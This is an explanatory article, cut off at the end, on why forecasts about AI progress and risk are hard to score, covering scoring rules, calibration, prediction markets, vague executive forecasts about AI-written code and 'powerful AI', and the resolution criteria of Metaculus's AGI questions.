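# Why forecasts about AI risk are hard to score: vague claims, moving goalposts and prediction markets

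## What it takes to score a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some level of ability, what it will do to society, and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Researchers, company executives, hobbyists and traders all make such estimates. Scoring a forecast means measuring how closely it matched what happened, so that outsiders can tell which forecasters are good and which are only confident. The methods come largely from meteorology, where forecasters usually learn the outcome within days and make the next forecast right away. The outcome of an AI forecast may not be known for decades, and there may be few similar forecasts.

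### The parts of a scorable forecast

A scorable forecast has five parts: a claim, a date, a probability, *resolution criteria* and someone to apply them. *Resolution* is the decision, after the fact, on what the answer to a forecast question was, and the resolution criteria are the written conditions for making that decision. The remark that AI will put most programmers out of work before long may well be right, but nobody can score it because it has no deadline or probability and doesn't define "out of work".

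Metaculus, an online platform that collects probabilities from thousands of forecasters, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It suggests asking instead what score the US will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. People who disagree about much else can look up that score and agree on it, although somebody worried about collapse might fairly complain that this is a different question.

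Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, at least one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two questions. Metaculus resolves a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed. Forecasters get no score in either case.

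Only Metaculus administrators can resolve the platform's public questions. Under its question writing guidelines, the site rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. This policy is sensible for the administrators, but it favours questions whose answers can be looked up, such as a benchmark result, over those that require investigation.

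### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. Two are common for yes-or-no questions. Both use the stated probability, p, and the outcome, y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

If p is the forecast probability, the log score is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. The log score and the Brier score are both penalties, so lower is better and a perfect forecast gets 0. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but the log score has no upper limit, and a forecast of 0% for something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. Published versions differ. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the log score with the sign reversed, so that higher is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*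 (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) also reverses the sign, and its Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles its size on a yes-or-no question.

Suppose A says there is a 10% chance of some particular AI accident within a year, and B says 1%.

| | A says 10% | B says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
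| Log score if it happens | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Log score if it does not | 0.105 | 0.010 |

If the accident happens, both forecasters score badly, but A does less badly. The Brier score separates them by only 0.17, because both are already near the worst possible score, while the log score separates them by 2.3. If there is no accident, B scores only slightly better on either rule. Metaculus says it prefers log scores because of this sensitivity below 10% and above 90%, since it wants to forecast consequential events in the tails. But moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not. Metaculus also limits yes-or-no forecasts to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%, so someone who puts a risk at one in a million cannot enter that number.

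If a forecaster's points equal the probability they gave to what happened, they can score better by misreporting the odds, even when they know them exactly. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on 6. The honest answer, about 17%, scores 0.72 points on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80.

A scoring rule is *proper* if nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating something other than their real belief, and *strictly proper* if every other statement has a higher expected penalty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. If someone believes the probability is q and says p, their expected penalty is

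q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster can't control the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. The expected penalty under the log score, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also lowest at p = q. In the die example, the average log penalty is 0.45 for an honest forecast of 17%, 0.54 for 5% and about 0.5 for 30%.

Improper rules cause trouble with real data too. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 records of two-day forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. The forecasting system was overconfident, with errors about 1.55 times as large as the spread of its forecasts implied. They used different scoring rules to find the best factor by which to multiply that spread. The best factor was between 1.6 and 2.4 under four proper rules, but 0.05 under the counterpart of the points-for-probability rule, which would have made the overconfident forecasts twenty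 times narrower.

However, two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out. Suppose A and B repeat their forecasts over many similar cases, and the accident happens in 5% of them. B gets the better Brier score, being off by four percentage points where A is off by five. But A gets the better log score, because that rule penalises B so heavily for each accident. For rare disasters, then, the choice of rule can determine who ranks higher, and that choice is a judgement about which mistakes matter most.

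Questions that stay open for years are also hard to score because people revise their forecasts. Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole planned life of a question. If the question resolves early, the remaining time counts as zero, the same score as making no forecast. This prevents forecasters from exploiting questions that can resolve Yes early but No only at the end, such as Metaculus's example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030. Without the zeros, a forecaster could start near 100% and drop later, knowing that the early days would carry most weight only if the answer was Yes. Many questions about AI can also resolve Yes early but No only at the end.

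For a date or a quantity, forecasters can give a probability distribution. The usual penalty is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible cutoff ("by 2030?", "by 2031?" and so on). If a forecaster names a single value, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome, so someone who says 2030 for an event that happens in 2033 gets a penalty of three years.

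### Calibration and information

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of a calibrated forecaster, for whom things called 70% likely happen roughly 70% of the time. Checking this requires a set of forecasts, because a single forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell people almost nothing about which events will happen. Suppose that 20 of 100 events happen. C knows only this overall frequency, the *base rate*, and says 20% every time. D says 80% for 20 of the events, of which 16 happen, and 5% for the other 80, of which 4 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only D's forecasts help people choose which events to prepare for, because D gave a high probability to 16 of the 20 that happened.

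C's Brier score averages 0.16, while D's averages 0.07. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a standard way to split an average score into a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. C's score is 0 − 0 + 0.16, and D's is 0 − 0.09 + 0.16. Weather forecasters call C's method the climatological forecast. For example, they might use the historical record for July 4 as the forecast for the next July 4. Gneiting and Raftery note that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack *sharpness*, meaning they spread probability too widely to be of much use.

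### Baselines and the Bayes factor

A score means little without a baseline to compare it with. Answering 50% to every question requires no knowledge and gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. An average Brier score of 0.10 beats that baseline, but if only 5% of the events happened, answering 5% every time would have done better, with a score of 0.0475. The 50% baseline is especially easy to beat on questions about dramatic events, because most of them resolve No.

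Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which for the Brier score is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average penalty to the baseline's. D's skill score against C is 1 − 0.07/0.16, or about 0.56. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, although for the Brier score the gain from misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. They add that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only when both faced the same set of situations, since some sets are easier than others. Metaculus publishes two scores. One compares a forecaster with a baseline that treats all outcomes as equally likely, and the other, the Peer score, compares them with everyone else who forecast the same question. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so one person can score above zero only if someone else scores below it.

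The most direct way to compare two forecasters who disagree is the *Bayes factor*, the probability one gave to the outcome divided by the probability the other gave. If the accident happens, the factor is 0.10/0.01, or 10 in A's favour. If it does not, the factor is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 in B's favour. An observer who had thought A and B equally credible should favour A by 10 to 1 in the first case and B by 1.1 to 1 in the second. An observer who had started at 20 to 1 for B would still favour B by 2 to 1 after the accident. The logarithm of the Bayes factor, which the statistician I. J. Good called the weight of evidence, is the difference between the two log scores, about 2.3 when the accident happens. Bayes factors multiply as forecasts accumulate, so if A and B make the same forecasts every year, it takes about 24 years without an accident to offset one accident.

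### Markets and platforms that pool probabilities

People also express forecasts by trading. An *event contract* pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a price of $0.60 is usually read as a 60% chance of the event. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can buy at that price and expect to gain ten cents per contract. Wolfers and Zitzewitz's *Prediction Markets* (2004) adds that this reading assumes traders care only about average gains, not risk, and that over long periods the time value of the money tied up in the contract also matters.

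The date in a contract matters as much as the event. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a 2003 contract that paid $100 if John Poindexter, a US defence official, was out of his post by the end of August. The price was near 40 until reports that he would resign pushed it to around 80 within minutes. The reports gave no date, so for most of the month traders were betting less on whether he would go than on when, and the price gradually fell back toward 50. On August 12 Poindexter wrote that he would leave on the 29th, and the contract closed at 96.

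Kalshi and Polymarket run markets of this kind for real money, and Manifold runs them with play money. Such markets have grown quickly. US-regulated exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to *Prediction Markets* (2026), a notice from their regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Most of the activity has nothing to do with AI. The Congressional Research Service notes that sports reportedly make up more than 85% of trading on Kalshi.

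Forecasters on Metaculus enter probabilities instead of buying shares or staking money, so each person's forecasts can be scored. The site also publishes the median forecast, giving more weight to recent entries, and this can be scored too. A market price can be scored as if it were a stated probability, but a single purchase at $0.60 shows only that the buyer thought the contract was worth more than that.

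### Which AI forecasts receive an answer

Some forecasts about AI give dates for capabilities, such as when a system will pass a named test. These often get an answer, because somebody runs the test or the deadline passes. Forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities, are harder to settle because definitions of AGI differ. Metaculus counts a question about when AGI will arrive among its most cited, and any such question can resolve only under the definition in its criteria.

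Forecasts of AI's effects on society can be only partly scored. Governments publish unemployment figures on a schedule, so a question about the rate in 2030 will resolve. But how much of the change AI caused can't be measured directly, because no one can observe the same economy without AI. Many of these forecasts are also conditional, such as a forecast that unemployment will pass some level if AGI arrives by some date. Metaculus handles this with a pair of questions, one that applies if the condition is met and one that applies if it isn't. It annuls the question that turns out not to apply, so forecasts on that question are not scored.

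Probabilities of catastrophe are also hard to score. A forecast with a deadline resolves No if the date passes without a catastrophe, but we may learn little from that, as the Bayes factor of 1.1 between A and B indicates. A forecast without a deadline can never resolve No. If the event is human extinction, nobody will be left to record a Yes. Questions about smaller disasters, such as an accident that kills a stated number of people, could resolve either way with someone still alive to score them.

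## Vague claims: how wording keeps a forecast from being scored

Many public forecasts about AI lack at least one of the parts needed to score them. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, announced that AI now wrote all of his code. He thought most of the industry would see "similar stats in the coming months", although some would take longer than others (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). The forecast gives no threshold for "similar", no deadline and no probability, and "most of the industry" could mean most companies or most programmers. If few companies had reached 100% by the summer, Cherny could have said that the rest were among those that needed longer.

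Other forecasts give a probability and a rough date but don't clearly define the outcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields in two, three or maybe four years. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", according to the transcript in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). People could argue for years about whether a model matches a Nobel Prize winner.

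In November 2026, Anthropic said in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it could "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The definition in Anthropic's written safety policy provides a threshold of sorts, but the forecast doesn't give a probability or a date.

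### Words in place of probabilities

In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the CIA officials responsible for the estimate, later recalled that he had meant odds of about 65%. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to the sentence what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 if "a serious possibility" meant 20% and 0.64 if it meant 80%.

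Readers also interpret the same phrase differently. In 1999, Richards Heuer, another CIA veteran, described a test in which 23 NATO officers put percentages on sentences that were identical except for the phrase expressing probability. The officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on most other phrases. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* cites Heuer's figures, an informal replication and several other studies to support the view that words such as "possibly" and "likely" can stand for hugely different degrees of confidence.

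The confusion can affect decisions as well as scores. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, repeats a story in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote that phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy never saw those odds and took the phrase as much more encouraging. The invasion failed, so a stated forecast of 25% would have received a good Brier score of 0.06.

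One proposed remedy is to infer the numbers from the words afterwards. Open Philanthropy wanted more validation of this method before relying on it. Kent's experience suggests why, since even the people who signed the sentence would have given very different numbers.

### Old forecasts that nobody can grade

Open Philanthropy makes long-range forecasts about its own grants and wanted to know how accurate such forecasts tend to be. A proper experiment would take ten years or more, so its researcher turned to old forecasts. The researcher first looked for published evaluations of large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but found only a few, all with serious limitations. The next attempt was to grade some past forecasting exercises directly, but the researcher soon decided that the results would not justify the effort. Finally, Open Philanthropy commissioned a new study,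 which aimed to include at least 400 forecasts, from the team behind one of the more transparent evaluations.

Some of the forecasts in that study are easy to check. One from 1972 put the concentration of carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which anyone can compare with the measurements. But a 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 didn't specify how often they had to be right to count as reliable. Another from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. A third forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, but it is unclear whether that is enough to meet the description.

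Most of the forecasters also gave no indication of how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration.

The team that did the commissioned study had to choose an interpretation, and treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. This led to some odd verdicts. One 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. This was fairly close to the true figure of 58.5%, but the share had already reached 55% in 1985, and the team marked the forecast wrong because of the five-year gap. The team could not sensibly apply the method to a forecast that fusion power would *not* be a significant source of energy in 2000. Open Philanthropy advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

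### Grading "90 percent of the code"

Amodei made a more precise forecast in the same talk, on March 10, 2025. Asked about jobs, he described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

The 90% forecast has a number and a window, which closed on September 10, 2025, but it doesn't specify whose code Amodei meant or what counts as writing it. He introduced the forecast with "what we are finding", which may refer to Anthropic's own experience. Fortune (2025) reported it as 90% of "all the code produced", and in a photo caption changed his "may" about the following year to "will".

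If Amodei meant all code, he was wrong. The Information, a technology news site, gave the forecast an F in early September 2025, a few days before the six months ended. Its percentages are weak evidence, because its reporters got them by asking Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot. Nolan's article has better figures. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, and a study published in *Science* in January 2026 found that AI wrote about 29% of Python functions by US programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Neither figure covers all code, but both are far below 90%.

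In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, takes the more charitable view that Amodei was talking about Anthropic alone. Drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees, he estimated in October 2025 that AI wrote about half of the lines that Anthropic *merged*, or added to a codebase that other staff use. A minority of teams had reached about 90%. He thought the company-wide share was closer to 90% than 50% if it also included scripts that staff run once and throw away, though this was hard to measure.

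The company's share kept rising after the deadline. Nolan reports that an Anthropic spokesperson put it at 70% to 90% in January 2026, while Cherny said "pretty much 100%". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80% as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Journalists reported different figures from it. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, while The Decoder gave the figure as "over 90".

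The clearest statement came in October 2026, when Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) points out in the Infobae news article *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also did not disclose how much of Claude's code goes into use without human corrections.

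| Reading of the forecast | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code, by September 2025 | About 30% at Microsoft and in US Python functions on GitHub | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic, by September 2025 | About 50% in October 2025 | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts, by September 2025 | Nearer 90% than 50% in October 2025 | Possibly true |
| Code merged by some Anthropic teams, by September 2025 | About 90% in October 2025 | Probably true |
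| Code contributions at Anthropic, at any date | Over 90% in September 2026 | True, but up to a year late |

Amodei has judged his forecast by its easier readings. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month he called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Greenblatt objected that Amodei never clearly corrected the first statement, so journalists understandably reported it. By early 2026 Amodei was saying that it had happened "at least at some places", in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. That describes what happened fairly, but few people who heard the original forecast would have thought it meant only some places.

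Even with an agreed reading, a score requires a probability, and Amodei had only said "I think". Greenblatt assumed that Amodei's median was four and a half months, the middle of the window, and that this meant about a 65% chance within six months. On the merged-code reading, a 65% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If "I think" meant 90%, the score is 0.81. Greenblatt guessed that his own forecast would have beaten Amodei's by a little over one bit, a Bayes factor of slightly more than two, so the miss was only weak evidence against Amodei's judgement. Greenblatt expected a reasonable version of the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it, between December 2025 and June 2026. If Anthropic only passed 90% that September, he was too optimistic as well.

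The share of code is also easy to misread as a measure of how much work AI has taken over. In the same prospectus, Anthropic reported that the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If engineers still wrote as much by hand as they did in 2024, when they wrote nearly all of the code, their share would be only about 1/45, or 2%, and Claude's would be 98%. Greenblatt similarly argued in 2025 that AI lets people easily produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share much faster than it raises useful output.

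No figure could have proved the second half of Amodei's statement wrong, because it said only that AI "may" be writing essentially all code by March 2026.

### Making "powerful AI by early 2027" precise

Anthropic has made a much bigger forecast in similarly loose terms. In a March 2025 blog post about its AI policy recommendations to the White House, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The term *powerful AI* comes from an essay by Amodei, who uses it for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

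Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, also by Greenblatt, is an attempt to turn this into something that could be proved wrong. Because intelligence is hard to compare, he asked what such a system could automate. He settled on three things:

- all or virtually all of the research and development that goes into AI itself
- virtually all the scientific research that can be done remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields
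- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that can be done remotely

The second and third don't require that AI do all this work at once, since there might not be enough computing power. Greenblatt took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, but allowed Anthropic the first half. If AI is obviously incapable of any of the three by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. He considered the first of the three the easiest to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies.

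The probability was harder to pin down, because Anthropic's wording varied between documents. The company wrote "we expect" in the blog post, but in the recommendations it wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the essay that the blog post cites, Amodei had written only that it could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. His estimate of two to four years, given at the Council on Foreign Relations in the same month as the recommendations, extends to March 2029. Greenblatt, whose own estimate in late 2025 was 6%, assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%.

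Reading "could" as 50% affects the eventual score. If the deadline passes without powerful AI, the Bayes factor is 0.94/0.50, or about 1.9 in Greenblatt's favour. If powerful AI arrives in time, it is 0.50/0.06, or about 8 in Anthropic's favour. The factors shrink to about 1.3 and 4 if "could" meant 25%. Greenblatt warned against concluding too much from a single miss.

He also wanted some evidence about the forecast before July 2027. Anthropic had published few intermediate forecasts, so he worked out what should happen first if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. Because progress in late 2025 was somewhat behind the scenario and Anthropic's date was earlier than the scenario's, he compressed the remaining timeline to about 60% of its length.

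| Date | What should have happened by then |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI makes research engineers 1.8 times as fast and usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Engineers are almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | Engineers are about 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | AI can do all or virtually all research engineering |
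| February 2027 | AI can do all or virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look roughly like the first row, mainly because of a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take a person. If the trend continued, that length would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Greenblatt guessed that the figure for real work inside AI companies would be about half that, or one working day.

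He took one objection to this fairly seriously. AI had been able to do software engineering on its own for only about 18 months, and another 18 months of such rapid progress might be enough to automate the job. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. But he thought that even full automation of engineering by then would probably not lead to powerful AI by early 2027, because a few skills that AI still lacked could delay it.

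The milestones let Greenblatt say in advance how he would change his mind. If the June 2026 row came true, he would raise his 6% to perhaps 15%. If 2026 went as he expected, he thought Anthropic should admit that its forecast was wrong.

However, outsiders can't easily check most of the rows. Anthropic reported a 45-fold increase in code per engineer for the third quarter of 2026, but we can't infer from this whether engineers had become five times as fast, because much of the extra code may be of little value. Europa Press wrote in November 2026 that people were still directing the development of Anthropic's models, which could be true with many different speed-ups.

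### What precision can cost

Making a claim precise can also leave out what the forecaster cared about. In his interview with Amodei, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recalled asking him three years earlier what to expect in three years. Amodei had said that an AI would be hard to tell from a well-educated human in an hour's conversation. Patel agreed that this had come true but was unsatisfied, because he had expected any system that good at conversation to automate large parts of white-collar work.

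Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code had the same problem. He told Patel that this was "a very weak criterion", and that people had mistaken it for a forecast that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers. He listed harder tests: AI writes all the code, then does 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, then does all of them, and finally demand for engineers falls by 90%. In the same conversation, he estimated that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by only 15% to 20%. Someone worried about jobs or runaway progress would learn more from a rough estimate of either than from an exact count of the lines AI writes.

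Open Philanthropy accepts a good deal of vagueness in its own forecasts because what matters most to a grant decision is often close to impossible to state exactly, or would take too long to. Colleagues can still learn from a loose forecast what the grant investigator expects. A possible compromise is to write down the vague claim, explain what it is meant to capture, and name a judge who will later decide whether it came true. Metaculus once asked whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" by the end of 2018 that a new kind of low-energy nuclear reaction worked. Two named people were to settle the question, and a panel of three physicists would decide if they disagreed. Using a judge keeps the question close to what people want to know, but forecasters must also predict how the judge will decide, and good judges are expensive.

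A less admirable reason for forecasters to stay vague is that critics target those who give numbers. Greenblatt worried that his criticism of Amodei would discourage other executives from making specific predictions, and he promised to go out of his way to praise those who made them.

Someone who writes a scenario may not be predicting anything. *AI 2027*, for example, puts specific events in specific months so that readers can see how one might lead to another. Even if each of ten events had a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have only a 35% chance. A missed date is therefore weak evidence against the author's general view. For its commissioned study, Open Philanthropy chose only documents whose authors had set out to say which events were more likely, not merely to "paint possible futures". But authors who don't want a scenario's misses counted against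 them can't take credit for its hits either, unless they said beforehand how likely each event was.

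## Resolution criteria: when a precise question asks the wrong thing

Precise questions about AI usually rely on a *proxy*, a checkable event that stands for something harder to check. For example, passing an exam may stand for general intelligence. The easier a proxy is to check, the less closely it may match what people meant to ask. A system might pass the exam without being generally intelligent, or be generally intelligent and never take the exam.

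Both possibilities affect the number a forecaster should enter. Suppose E thinks there is an 80% chance of AGI by some date. If AGI arrives, E gives only a 50% chance that anybody will have run the question's tests on it in time. If it doesn't, E gives a 10% chance that some lesser system will have passed them. E should enter

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

F thinks AGI has only a 40% chance, but is 90% sure that somebody would run the tests, and agrees with E about lesser systems. F should enter 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, the same as E's forecast. They will get the same score even though E thinks AGI is twice as likely as F does.

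### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus has two long-running questions about when AGI will arrive. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. It resolves when a single system can do four things that a typical college-educated person could easily do.

| Clause | Requirement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Consistently pass a Turing test as hard as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize | Arguably met, but the contest no longer exists |
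| Winograd schemas | Score 90% | Met |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score met, training condition probably not |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Explore all 24 rooms of this Atari game after less than 100 hours of play | No well-known attempt by a general system |

In a Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this kind, last ran in 2019, and nobody ever won its silver prize. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego gave judges five minutes with a person and an AI. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a character, the judges took it for the person 73% of the time. This would satisfy many people's idea of a Turing test, but a strict reader could still ask for longer conversations or more expert judges.

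A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can interpret only by using common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" must be the trophy. Language models passed 90% accuracy on a large collection of these sentences by 2022, and the test is no longer a useful measure of progress.

The required score for SAT mathematics, part of a US college entrance exam, is also out of date. GPT-4 got 700 out of 800 in 2023, well above the roughly 600 needed. But the limit of ten SAT exams in the training data, a sensible precaution against memorisation in 2020, has become harder to meet. Developers now train their models on much of the public internet, which contains far more than ten SAT exams, so they would have to filter the data and retrain a model just to meet it.

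Specialised programs have explored all of Montezuma's Revenge, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. The question also requires one system to do everything, and to be able to explain its exam answers and describe its progress in the game. On Manifold, one trader bet against "weak AGI" by the end of 2025 because of the Atari game and the single-system rule, in the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*

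Metaculus would also accept a credible statement from a developer that its system meets the criteria. To make that statement honestly, the developer would have to test the system on the Atari game and account for its training data, and companies have little to gain from either.

The harder question asks for the first "general" AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question, gives its criteria. A single system must be able to:

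- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions to expose the machine
- assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using suitable robotic hardware
- score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects
- solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, at the first attempt

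Leading models passed an average of 90% on MMLU in 2024. The 75% minimum for each subject is harder to apply because MMLU's answer key contains mistakes. Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the exam in 2024 and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they looked at, so a model that knew virology perfectly might still score below 75% in the subject. This matters only if the copy of the criteria being used includes the minimum. *Metaculus Question*, a page on the AI safety reference site Longterm Wiki, gives just the 90% average.

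Developers have mostly moved from APPS to harder programming tests, so a system could be good enough to pass APPS without anyone publishing a result. The long Turing test would take many hours of skilled judges' time, and Metaculus's administrators would then have to agree that the organisers had designed it well. No laboratory is known to have run such a test, or to have shown a general system building the car.

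Requiring a system to assemble a model Ferrari makes some sense, because many people would hesitate to call a system human-level if it couldn't do ordinary manual work. But Amodei's "powerful AI" does all its work through a computer, so a system could meet that definition and transform scientific research years before a robot under its control assembled the car.

### What the AGI dates measure

In October 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the weakly general system was September 3, 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 23, 2026 and November 1, 2029. For the general system, the median was November 8, 2030, with the middle half between March 2028 and October 2036. More than 1,700 people had made forecasts on each question.

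The forecast for the weakly general system therefore had a quarter of its probability on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters had probably not updated their entries. Others may have thought that an existing system met the criteria and that Metaculus would eventually backdate the answer.

The two medians have also moved in opposite directions. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for the weakly general system was 2026. By October 2025 it had moved later, to October 17, 2027, and a year after that it was only six weeks earlier. In March 2026, the median for the harder question was September 2032, according to Longterm Wiki, and it has since moved earlier, to November 2030.

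The forecast date for the easier question moved from 2026 to late 2027. A more likely explanation than disappointing progress in AI is that models had already met the clauses that depend on ability, and forecasters were increasingly guessing when someone would bother with the rest. Those include playing an old Atari game, which doesn't become more interesting to developers as their models improve.

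Other definitions give quite different dates. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) divides human cognition into ten equally weighted components, such as general knowledge, reasoning and working memory. The best models at the time scored about half of the total. But Johnson reports for the University of California that four academics at its San Diego campus have argued that AGI is already here. Someone who agreed with them could still forecast 2030 on Metaculus's harder question without contradicting themselves.

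The definition affects other forecasts too. Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI (the October median was 28), and whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI (1%). Both periods start on the date AGI counts as having arrived. If that date is three years late because nobody ran a test, forecasters who were right about the technology will still score poorly.

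The tests could also be too easy. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raised the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, might pass them all. Once the Metaculus question resolves, this market will resolve Yes if its creator feels it is absurd to call the winning system AGI. If unsure, the creator will probably poll a couple of AI safety researchers. The price was 76%, although only seven people had traded. This criterion is close to what people want to know, but traders can't look up whether it has been met.

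### The Millennium Prize problems

Mathematics should be easier to judge, since a proof is either right or wrong. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. Until 2026 only one, the Poincaré conjecture, had been solved.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. OpenAI published it as a paper and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

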